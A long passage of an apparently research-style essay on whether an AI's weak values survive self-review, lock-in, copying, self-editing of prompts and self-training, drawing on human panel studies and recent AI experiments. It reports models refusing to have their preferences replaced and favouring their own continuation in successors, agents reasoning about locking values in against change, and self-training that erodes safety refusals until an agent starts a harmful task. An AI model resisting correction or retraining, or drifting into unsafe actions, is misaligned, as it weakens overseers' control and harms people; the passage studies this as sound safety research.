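Suppose each review carries a 1% chance that the agent drops a weak value, and a dropped value never returns. Someone who reviews his values once a year for 50 years has a 0.99^50, or 61%, chance of keeping it. After 1,000 reviews, the chance is 0.004%. An AI that reviewed its values every hour would reach 1,000 reviews in six weeks.

If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves after every review, perhaps because keeping a value also makes it harder to edit, the risks from all reviews add up to 2%. The value then survives with probability 0.98 however long the agent lives. Half of the total risk comes from the first review. If the risk started at 30%, the probability of survival would settle near 0.51, so an agent whose values are becoming harder to edit could still lose a weak one early on.

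A value has some chance of lasting for ever only if the risks at all future reviews add up to a finite total. If the risk is 1% at the first review, a half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the agent is certain to drop the value eventually. It would probably take an extremely long time to do so:

| Risk of losing the value | Chance of having it after 50 reviews | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
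|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every review | 0.61 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the review | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 1%, halving after each review | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1% at every review, but a lost value has a 10% chance of returning at each later one | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Hunger resembles the case in the bottom row because the body brings it back. A long life endangers a weak value only in the top row, where the risk stays the same and nothing restores the value.

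A single human life gives little evidence about which row applies. Suppose an observer thinks the woman's interest in herons is equally likely to face a 1% risk each year or no risk at all. If the interest survives for thirty years, the observer should raise the probability of no risk from 50% to only 57%.

### How far people's values move

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly over many years, come closest to measuring the human rate of change. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) studied 1,599 Dutch adults who rated their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. For each of nine values, they calculated how closely the order of participants in 2008, from those who cared most about it to those who cared least, matched the order in 2020. The average correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean that everyone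 had kept their place and 0 that the 2008 order did not predict the 2020 order.

Most of that apparent change was probably noise in people's answers, or moods that passed. The correlation between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, was only 0.53. If real changes of that size had built up from one survey to the next, six steps would have left a correlation of about 0.02. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) report in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* that earlier research found an average correlation of only 0.75 even over six weeks.

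The order in which each person ranked the nine values was steadier, with an average correlation of 0.61 over the 12 years. It was 0.64 among people born between 1946 and 1964, and 0.48 among the youngest group, who were 21 on average at the start. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues also found that values settled as people left their early twenties. They questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart, and the correlation rose from 0.69 over the first interval to 0.77 over the second.

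In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues examined longer periods in Germany and concluded that values never stop developing. They followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. The importance of social order, politeness and tradition changed most on average, rising from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 and then returned to 4.76. A second panel covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, though only 22% gave answers spanning the whole period. Among those without higher education, openness to change fell from 3.00 to 2.57 on a four-point scale. Most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties.

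These shifts are real but modest, and some favor concern for others. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's own study found that universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of all people, became relatively more important throughout adult life. The study drew on 10,860 members of the Dutch panel aged 25 to 70. It included people who had missed surveys, because those who answer every survey for 12 years may be unusual.

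A change in one value also tends to come with changes in others. *The structure of intraindividual value change* found in four longitudinal studies that when one value became more important to a person, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. A weak value might therefore fade when a stronger conflicting value grows, or strengthen when a compatible one does.

Low importance doesn't seem to make a value unstable. The Dutch respondents rated an exciting life and social recognition lowest. Over 12 years, an exciting life had a correlation of 0.47, close to the highest of the nine values, while social recognition had the lowest, at 0.38. But most people hold these values to some degree, and a lower rating on a questionnaire doesn't show whether someone has lost the value or just cares less about it. No panel study has tracked motives as minor as a liking for herons. The human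 baseline is therefore a slow change in priorities over two or three decades, and nobody has measured how often people lose a value entirely.

### Contracts that settle bets

Even if no review removes a weak value, its weight may shrink. In the pizza example, the merged mind doubled the anchovy hater's score, added the lover's and kept those weights permanently. The economist John Harsanyi proved that fixed weights are right for any Pareto-optimal agreement, meaning one that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for another. His theorem assumes that the parties hold the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) work out what happens when their beliefs differ.

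In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, they get 20 each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, although one of them will get nothing.

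No fixed weights can produce that policy. If Alice's score has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r, the robot compares 30r for giving Alice the cake, 20 for halving it and 30(1 − r) for giving it to Bob. None of these values depends on the colour, so the colour can affect the choice only when two options tie. Critch and Russell show that even breaking ties by colour doesn't produce the policy.

The robot should instead multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed:

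current weight = starting weight × P(observations, given the robot's actions),

where P comes from that party's own beliefs. Say both start with a weight of 1 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1, so giving her the whole cake scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it chooses in this way at every step, for some pair of starting weights. It must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that party.

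The parties have in effect bet their influence on their beliefs. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule, which makes a hypothesis more probable when it predicts well. But here a party that predicts well also gets more say over what the agent pursues.

Such bets could leave a weak value with almost no weight. Suppose one subagent holds the weak value and another the strong one, with starting weights in the ratio 1 to 9. The first gives some event a probability of 0.6, the second gives it 0.7, and the event happens every time. Each occurrence multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. After 10 occurrences the ratio is about 1 to 42, and after 100 it is about 1 to 45 million.

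If each subagent values resources logarithmically, its share is proportional to its weight. The weak value would then get about 2,200 stars out of a galaxy of 100 billion. After another 100 occurrences, it would get less than a thousandth of one star.

The weak value loses influence here because its subagent predicts badly, and its low starting weight has nothing to do with the rate of decline. If the event happened only 60 times in 100, as the weak value's subagent expected, the weak value would overtake the strong one:

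| Times the event happens in 100 | Odds, weak value to strong value |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 65 | 1 to 8.6 |
| 70 | 1 to 78 |
| 100 | 1 to 45 million |

Over a long life, even small disagreements are enough to make the weak value's odds tiny. If its subagent had assigned the event a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.6, and the event had happened 1,000 times in a row, the odds would have fallen to about 6 in 100 million.

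### Do the parts of one mind disagree about facts?

The woman's interests in work and in birds draw on the same eyes and memory. If both interests rely on the same beliefs, the probabilities multiply both weights by the same amount, so the ratio between them never changes. This is the special case in which Harsanyi's fixed weights hold. The same is true of an AI whose values all depend on a single model of the world, so a long life would not reduce the weak value's relative weight in this way.

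The theorem also requires each party to know what the others believe and still not want to change its mind. Parts of a mind that can exchange evidence would usually come to agree, or at least have less to bet on.

Wishful thinking is one likely exception. On Friday evening the drinker believes he will drink just this once, while on Monday he expects one drink to lead to more. If his mind settled bets between these two outlooks, influence would pass from the Friday outlook to the Monday one each time one drink led to more. People have no mechanism for settling such bets, which may be why he is just as optimistic the next Friday.

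Disagreement could also last in an AI made by joining two separately trained systems, or in one whose shards learned from different situations and rarely activated together. A concern for humans might then come with a belief about them, such as that they will keep their agreements. Each broken agreement would reduce the concern's weight, even though it is possible to care what happens to people without thinking they are reliable.

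Critch suggests that if a single person followed a policy of this kind, the shift towards one set of values might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question. An AI that lost a weak value this way might similarly conclude that it had learned something, and see no mistake to correct.

A weak subagent could gain weight by trading information, because a party that knows the other has seen something useful may give up some influence to learn it. It could also refuse to give up influence when it loses a bet. Critch and Russell note that their contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled, and a subagent that had kept its veto would have a strong incentive not to. Pareto-optimality alone doesn't guarantee a weak subagent anything, because a policy that serves one party and ignores the other completely is also Pareto-optimal. The starting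 weights therefore still depend on what each subagent could do without an agreement.

### Locking a value in

Value lock-in means permanently fixing an agent's values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about the long-term future of civilisation, argues that advanced AI will make lock-in much easier. In the past, rulers died, and they could not precisely choose their successors' values or build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Digital minds don't age, and designers could choose what those minds prefer.

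Self-modification could lock in a preference directly. In one of the essay's examples, a zealot makes himself unshakeably certain of his religion. In another, someone adopts both a wish to obey a religious teacher and a wish to keep that wish. An AI that cares slightly about humans could likewise want to keep caring, and would then count deleting that concern as a loss in itself, in addition to any resulting harm to humans.

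An agent might not need to protect a value perfectly from the start. A Forethought essay uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. If an agent protected a value in the same way, 17 such stages would cover more than a million years. With a 1% risk of failure at each stage, the value would have about an 84% chance of surviving all 17. According to the essay, shocks should also become rarer once a civilisation has made nearly every discovery it will ever make. An agent with little left to learn might likewise have fewer reasons to review its values.

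Lock-in preserves the values an agent has at the time, at their current weights. The Friday drinker who froze his preferences on Friday evening got one last drink because his wish to drink was stronger then. An AI's strongest values would probably determine when it locks in and what it includes, and it might leave the weak value out or fix a formula that gives that value no resources. Forethought's examples, such as religious faith and loyalty to a party, are preferences that people hold strongly.

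### Copies and checks

Copying an AI could either protect a weak value or expose it to more reviews. Suppose 100 copies each go through 50 reviews, and each review has a 1% risk of removing the value. If the copies are identical and face identical situations, they all decide alike, and the value survives with probability 0.61, just as it would in one AI. If they decide independently, about 60 copies will still have the value at the end. But if they share one set of parameters, so that an edit by any copy changes all of them, the value goes through 5,000 reviews and has practically no chance of surviving.

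If the risk never falls, making independent copies only delays the loss. After 1,000 reviews each, about four copies in 100,000 would still have the value, which is too few to matter if the majority decides what the group does. Competition between copies could be worse. Suppose that 60 copies keep a concern for humans and 40 lose it, and the 40 multiply 1% faster each year because they use no resources on people. After 1,000 years, they would outnumber the others by about 14,000 to 1.

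We can't use Critch's theorem to predict the outcome of bargains among such copies, because it assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment. Critch calls that assumption highly inappropriate for a machine that somebody may copy or simulate.

A stored copy that never runs is safer because it holds no reviews. In Forethought's main example, a government assigns an AI to enforce a constitution and keeps copies of the AI in several places. It periodically reloads the original to check that the versions now in charge still have the same goals. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. A person can't bring back their twenty-year-old self to check their current values in this way.

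Checks that catch and reverse the loss of a value are the best reason to think an AI's values could be more stable than a person's. If they caught and reversed 99 out of 100 losses, a 1% risk of loss per review would fall to 0.01%, and the value's chance of surviving 1,000 reviews would rise from 0.004% to 90%.

A weak value is the hardest kind to check. Comparing parameters shows that something has changed, but the parameters of an AI that keeps learning change all the time, and the comparison doesn't show which value has weakened. Comparing behaviour is slow. If a value decides one choice in a million, a checker would have to watch about three million ordinary choices to have a 95% chance of seeing it decide even one. It would be quicker to offer the AI choices that its strong values don't settle, such as one between two data centre sites that are equally good by those values, where herons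 nest on only one. But the test's designer would already have to know about the herons and want the AI to keep caring about them.

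## Language models that rewrite their own instructions: which stated values last

Many language models run with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Some researchers have let models edit these instructions. This is a mild form of self-modification because it doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't delete a value learned in training. But it shows which values a model writes into its instructions when it can choose freely, and which ones it later removes.

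### An empty page and permission to stop

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and let them fill it. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It could then adopt the draft, abandon it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. One version of the task set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked for a better version of itself without defining "better". Each model did each version three times, for a total of 54 runs. The usual limit was 20 rounds per run.

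| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Each model had nine runs, so one run changes its figure in the first column by 11 percentage points, but the gap between the Claude models and GPT-4o is too wide for that to matter. The task also had some effect, as models ended 83% of the runs that had no goal and only 39% of those that asked for improvement.

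Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds to check whether the round limit had cut it short, but it still didn't stop. The prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words for most of the run, while roughly 30% of its distinct words were new each round. The output at round 50 included a claim of "remarkable evolution", although the rewrite had kept the same eight sections and changed adjectives such as "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

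Stroganov tested whether such edits had any effect by having the models answer their own test questions under the old and new prompts, then judge the answers blind, in both orders. GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart for any of 20 edits. In 18 comparisons, GPT-5.1 chose the answers from its older prompt eight times and those from the newer one three times. An outside judge might have detected differences that the models did not.

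Each time a model revises its instructions, it may drop a weak value. The Claude models averaged about three rounds of revision, far fewer than GPT-4o, so they had fewer chances to drop one.

### Which values stayed in the text

Stroganov used a language model to label the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. They were usually present from the first prompt, and GPT-4o kept them through its 101 rounds even as its vocabulary changed. Helpfulness fell just short of this threshold because GPT-4o included it in only four runs.

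These values probably came from training. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, with no prompt and no editing, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. The margins were small, from 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers also deliberately train models to be honest, so the survival of honesty is weak evidence about whether a value that training instilled only weakly would last.

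The less common values are more informative. Admitting uncertainty appeared in six to nine runs of each Claude model and of GPT-5.1, but in only one run each of GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Claude Sonnet never presented safety as a value in nine runs. The Claude models wrote safety down as a rule to follow, and the analysis counted only what a prompt presented as good in itself, so a value's absence from the list is poor evidence that the value is weak.

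Stroganov also tracked groups of words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty from one prompt to the next. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one group vanished completely between two versions. Six runs ended after a single prompt, which left no later version to compare, so the rate among the other 48 was 46%. The Claude models lost words by shortening their prompts, while GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept replacing old terms with new ones.

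In the most drastic case, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet had concluded that values produce behaviour and that instructions for applying them are overhead. It also cut the words for helpfulness and uncertainty. Sonnet tried the final prompt in more than 15 situations and found that it did no worse than a 50-word version. A model could easily lose a weak value this way, because a value that determines very few choices would rarely make a difference in 15 conversations.

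The figure of 22 runs probably overstates the loss of values. The word group for honesty includes "honest" and "truth" but not "transparent", so a model that replaced "honest" with "transparent" would appear to have dropped honesty. Words from a missing group could also return a few rounds later. But none of the four values is minor, and minor values might well drop out of the text more often.

How often the prompts mentioned the user depended on the task. The user appeared in 99% of prompts when Stroganov asked for a better version, but in only 31% when he asked for a happier one, and in fewer than 10% for GPT-4o, Grok-4 and the Claude models. Mentions of people in general fell less. Nobody had told the models to care less about users, but their new goal gave them less reason to mention users. This resembles the woman who gives all her hours to work and none to birds. It is unknown whether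 models with these prompts would treat anyone worse, because the blind comparisons covered only the runs that asked for a better version.

### Training puts the values back

Rewriting a system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so a value instilled by training remains after the model has deleted every mention of it. If Claude Sonnet deletes the word "helpful" from its prompt, it still starts the next session with the same training in helpfulness. Models in system prompt experiments are therefore in nearly the same position as humans, who can change how they describe themselves but not drives such as a dieter's hunger.

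Some evidence suggests that this restoring force is strong. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents running Claude Opus 4.5 that reverted from an assigned persona to the underlying model's identity, although they remembered having been the persona. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) likewise argues that training after the initial phase often outweighs a model's edits to its own description.

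Stored memories can also outweigh the prompt. Tallam changed a model's self-description from careful to brisk and decisive, let it accumulate memories of users who liked fast answers, and then restored the original description. A second model scored the briskness of the answers at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only five tasks, but it shows why reading a prompt can mislead someone about a model's values. The model may still follow a value that is missing from the prompt, or fail to follow one that someone has put back.

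### Values edited for the sake of a score

Unlike Stroganov's models, the agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) had an outside measure of success. They ran on Claude Opus 5 and improved a program over 15 sessions, with only their saved files as memory between sessions. Each agent outside the two control groups read a value statement of about 130 words, based on one of four broad groups of values in Schwartz's theory. The openness statement favoured bold rewrites, conservation favoured small, proven steps, self-enhancement focused on beating the record, and self-transcendence focused on the good of everyone the work might reach. One control group had no values, and the other had an irrelevant statement.

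In the main experiments, the agents could not change their value statements. Across six tasks, agents given openness values scored higher on average than agents given no values, while those given conservation or self-transcendence values scored lower. Self-transcendence is the value closest to concern for other people, so an agent that cared only about its score would have a reason to remove that statement if it could.

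Liang and colleagues tested editing on only one task, a programming contest problem about drawing a fishing net that encloses mackerel but not sardines. Each group had ten runs, and these were the average scores:

| Starting values | Agents could not edit them | Agents could edit them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
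| Irrelevant statement | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst groups fell from about 60,000 to about 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. Self-transcendence had not lowered scores on this task, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do with a concern for others when it lowers their scores.

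From a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the edited statements grew to several times their original length and that most became highly specific to the task. The agents seem to have reinterpreted their values rather than removed them. An agent that had deleted "take the smallest, most-verified step" should have ended up with a shorter statement and scored like the agents with no values, but the conservation group still scored clearly below those agents. The agents seem to have worked out what caution or boldness meant for fishing nets and moved towards similar methods in the process.

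There are two reasons for doubt. A statement can get longer while its original content is lost among notes about the task. The remaining gap in scores may also come from the code, because each session built on programs written in earlier sessions, when the values were still close to the originals.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the edited statements to new agents, without the old code, on a different task such as Tetris. If the original agents had reinterpreted their values, new agents with the edited openness statement should still make bolder changes than those with the edited conservation statement. If the original agents had removed the values, both new groups should behave like agents given no values. Swapping saved programs between the groups would show how much the code contributed. Researchers would also need to record when each original instruction disappeared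 from the text. The fishing task provides a clear behavioural sign to look for: with fixed values, every conservation run ended with a column-by-column search and no openness run did.

The irrelevant statement was close to a planted weak value. It described a fondness for birdsong, muted colours and the day the swifts return, which have little to do with fishing nets. Liang and colleagues report how well the agents scored when they were free to edit the statement, but not whether these preferences were still in it at the end.

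### Changes that models say they would refuse

Other researchers have asked models which changes they would accept. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of five models with public parameters to identify with their parameters, running process, model family, goal or preferences. The training examples defined what "I" meant but expressed no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or decline proposals such as replacing its stable preferences with a different set that would do the job equally well.

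Hao and Ho report that each version became more likely to refuse the change that would end whatever it identified with. They describe the increases as relative to the untrained models, but averages of their own figures for individual models give a different picture:

| The version identifies with | Reported increase in refusals | Untrained models that refused | Trained versions that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
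| Its parameters | 45 points | 53% | 71% |
| Its running process | 52 points | 29% | 62% |
| Its model family | 27 points | 39% | 82% |
| Its goal | 8 points | 69% | 69% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 97% | 91% |

The reported increases are closer to the gaps between each version and the other four trained versions. Training a model to identify with its preferences did not make it more protective of them, because untrained models already refused nearly every time to have their preferences replaced. Training it to identify with something else often made it less protective. Versions that identified with their model family refused in only 41% of answers. So how strongly a model defends its values may depend on whether it regards them as part of itself, as in the studies where people guarded the traits they considered fundamental.

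Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. Untrained models made the successor a continuation of themselves 4% of the time and otherwise had it follow the operator. Versions that identified with their family chose continuation 48% of the time, compared with 44% for those that identified with their goals and 43% for those that identified with their preferences. When the versions could increase the share of one self-description in the successor's training data, they favoured their own in 67% to 88% of answers.

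Models also chose whether their successor should have their current preferences or different ones. Untrained models kept their current preferences about 97% of the time. When they configured a successor for an unrelated system, they kept that system's current preferences just as often, so they seem to favour continuity in general more than their own values.

In all of these cases, the models stated what they would choose in invented situations, and refusing had no downside for them. Under the theoretical argument for goal preservation, a model would refuse on those terms even if its preference were very slight. It is harder to predict what happens to a weak value when deleting it brings some benefit. The proposals also always concerned a whole set of preferences rather than a single minor one.

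### Planting a weak value

None of these studies gave a model a weak value and tracked what happened to it. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built much of what such a test would need. They placed 25 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world with little water. Each agent had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, both listing its values and moral boundaries. The software saved the editable copy at regular intervals, whether or not the agent had changed it. In nine runs, the agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of them against self-deception.

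But revisions were rare. In a separate trial of 40 time steps, eight of 75 agents changed their profiles. Ng and colleagues warn that a new boundary in the text doesn't show a change in values or actions. They had no comparison group of agents without assigned profiles, so they could not tell adaptation from the effects of the model's training.

A direct test should use a value that the model doesn't already have. A liking for herons would be a poor choice, since models trained on human writing probably favour wildlife already. Researchers could instead give an AI that buys factory parts a slight preference for suppliers in coastal towns, and measure that preference before the AI starts editing its instructions. Between two equal offers, an ordinary model should pick the coastal supplier about half the time. The altered model might pick it nine times in ten but refuse to pay more than 1%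 extra.

One group of models would have this liking only in their editable instructions, where nothing would restore it. A second group would have it trained into their parameters, so it would return in every session. The difference between the groups would measure how much the value's persistence depends on restoration. The researchers would also need models that had the liking but could not edit anything, and models that could edit their instructions but had never had the liking.

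The models would buy parts for 100 rounds, earn a score for low prices, and revise their instructions after each round. A penalty for every word in the instructions would give them a reason to drop the liking. In some runs, a copy of the model that shared the liking would approve or reject each edit, and in others a copy without it would. Comparing these runs would test whether a weak value is more likely to last when the copy reviewing the edits shares it.

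The researchers would offer each model new choices between suppliers at regular intervals. A model that still paid up to 1% extra for coastal suppliers would have kept the value and its share of the budget. A model that chose coastal suppliers only when prices were equal would have kept the value but stopped spending on it. If it began to favour ports on lakes, or any town with cheap shipping, it would have reinterpreted the value. If it chose coastal suppliers only half the time even after the researchers told it that price no longer mattered, it would probably have lost the value. The researchers would repeat these choices with the original instructions restored and the model's memory cleared, to find where any change was stored.

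The test would need many more revisions than the existing studies provide. In Stroganov's nine runs with Claude Opus 4.5, the model revised its first prompts only 16 times. If each revision had a 1% chance of deleting a weak value, the chance of seeing no deletion in 16 revisions would be 85%. At the same risk, about 19 out of 30 runs of 100 rounds would lose the value.

The model still could not change its own parameters in this test. If it also chose the data for its next round of training, it could weaken the liking in its parameters too, perhaps by accident, since self-training can erode even safety behaviour that nobody decided to remove.

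## Agents that retrain on their own output: values lost without a decision

An AI can lose a value while it trains itself to get better at something else. This is value drift, a change in an agent's values that the agent did not choose. An AI that decides to delete a value, by contrast, has at least compared the future with and without it.

The theorem that a realistic agent preserves its goals doesn't cover this kind of loss. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, even when it changes how an agent behaves. In self-training, each step changes the parameters according to a rule like

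new parameters = old parameters + η × (direction that raises the task score fastest),

where η sets the size of the step. If the score measures only correct answers to coding problems, a concern for humans has a weight of exactly zero in this calculation. The same parameters may support both the coding and the concern, so a step that improves one can damage the other. No subagent gets a chance to bargain or use a veto, because the procedure never compares keeping the value with losing it.

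### What self-training did to refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-training makes models less safe. Their most detailed results concern Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and solves them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model earns rewards for correct solutions and for problems it can learn from.

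Shao and colleagues compared each of four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. They gave each version three sets of harmful requests, with 400, 300 and about 21,000 items, and used other language models to judge whether the answers were safe. They also asked the two coding models to write 160 pieces of malware and counted the refusals.

| Model | HarmBench, safe answers | HEx-PHI, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | Malware requests refused |
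|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell, though chance could explain some of the drops on the two smaller tests. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before self-training and only one afterwards. It wrote code on request throughout its training, which may be why its refusals of malware requests fell most.

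When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two of the smaller models, testing them every ten steps, safety on HarmBench trended gradually downwards. They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on increasingly difficult tasks generated by another part of the system. In 140 risky cases, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before self-training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten people on social media, but afterwards it opened an image editor and began the task.

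The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons why safety might fade faster than skill. Safety training seems to act along a narrow set of directions in the parameters, which further training easily disturbs. Safety training can also lower a model's reasoning scores, so training for higher scores may favour changes that undo it.

Shao and colleagues found similar problems in agents that changed something other than their parameters. A coding agent's refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% once it could use memories of earlier work. A simulated customer service agent suddenly became less safe after it gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with success. Agents that made and reused their own tools acted unsafely in about two thirds of cases, and even the best model rejected only 7% of outside tools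 containing hidden malicious code. These two tests measured how careless the agents were, not whether they had become more careless. An automatic search for a better coding workflow cut refusals from 36% to 6%. The chosen workflow generated three answers and tended to select the most detailed, which could also be the most harmful.

### Separating self-modification from chance

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing overall safety before and after self-modification doesn't show that it caused any particular failure. It also criticises the misevolution study for relying on existing tests, which miss updates that are harmless in one setting but cause harm much later in another. The first objection is less serious for the Absolute Zero results, since a fall of six to nine points on 21,000 requests is very unlikely to be chance. It is more serious for agents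 that act over many steps, because two runs of the same agent can differ widely.

SEABench tests personal assistants whose parameters stay fixed. Each works for a fictional user whose email, calendar, finances and other records fill 89 files. Depending on the test, the agent can rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or reusable tools. It first does ordinary tasks and updates itself in response to feedback. The researchers then stop the updates and give it tasks in which something it learned earlier might be unsafe. A copy of the agent that never updated itself does the same tasks. A failure counts only if the copy stays safe and a language model judge traces the failure to an earlier update.

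By this standard, the updated agents failed 316 of 720 tests and their twins failed none. The zero means little, because the software had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the updated agent failed. Across all the task versions the software tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). Only the updated agent failed in 514 versions, and only the twin failed in 242. Self-modification therefore seems to have increased failures, but many would have happened without it. Because the software was searching for failures, the eight-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary use.

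Some of the harmful updates added rules with words like "always", and these rules took priority over a safety instruction at the top of the same file. The instruction was still there and the model's parameters had not changed, so deleting the new rules would probably have restored the old behaviour. This is closer to the case of the woman who gives none of her 55 hours to birds than to removing a value.

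Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, explain how harmless experience can have this effect. They gave seven models memories of only harmless tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests. GPT-4o, working as a web agent, went from carrying out 37% of them to 51%. With extra instructions of the same length instead of the memories, it carried out 38%, so the increase came from the memories' content rather than the added length. The memories recorded how to complete tasks but never when to refuse one. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

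### Why a lost value may be hard to put back

Developers who notice a loss can retrain the model. Shao and colleagues tried this on the smaller base model, whose safety on HarmBench had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%. A short round of safety training raised it to 62.75%.

Repair could become harder as an agent keeps modifying itself. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit that improves an agent's performance now can weaken its ability to learn later. In one example, a program uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes, and can add a higher power of x whenever that improves its score.

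Suppose the program has ten points to learn from. A polynomial of degree nine can match any labels on ten points, including wrong ones, so a perfect match is no evidence that the program will be right on an eleventh. If the ten points were corrections from a developer, the program could match all ten and still be wrong everywhere between them.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the models its edits can reach. They recommend accepting an edit only if it improves performance on separate data by a set margin and keeps complexity under a cap. An agent that loses this guarantee may still be able to learn, since large neural networks can often memorise their training data and still handle new cases well.

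Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the idea to human correction. An agent might discard the concepts it needs to understand consent because they don't improve its score, or change its learning rule so that corrections have less and less effect. It could do either without wanting to resist its developers, and it could still pass familiar safety tests.

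There is little evidence for this so far. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one classifier up to a set limit and another to more than twice that limit. Both were about 92% accurate, but a later correction improved the first by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. The difference is much smaller than the reported variation of 0.003 to 0.004, and neither classifier edited its own learning rule. If the effect occurs in larger systems, it would make lost values harder to restore by retraining.

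### Is refusing a weak value?

These experiments mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a tendency to refuse may not be the kind of value that makes up a value coalition. A model could refuse because a request resembles others it learned to refuse, without caring what happens to anyone. None of the experiments tests whether a model would give up something else it values to prevent harm.

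Even a behaviour that seems strong, such as refusing harmful requests, can apparently fade when the training score doesn't measure it. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, began with three models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training on reasoning problems, the models refused 70% to 75%.

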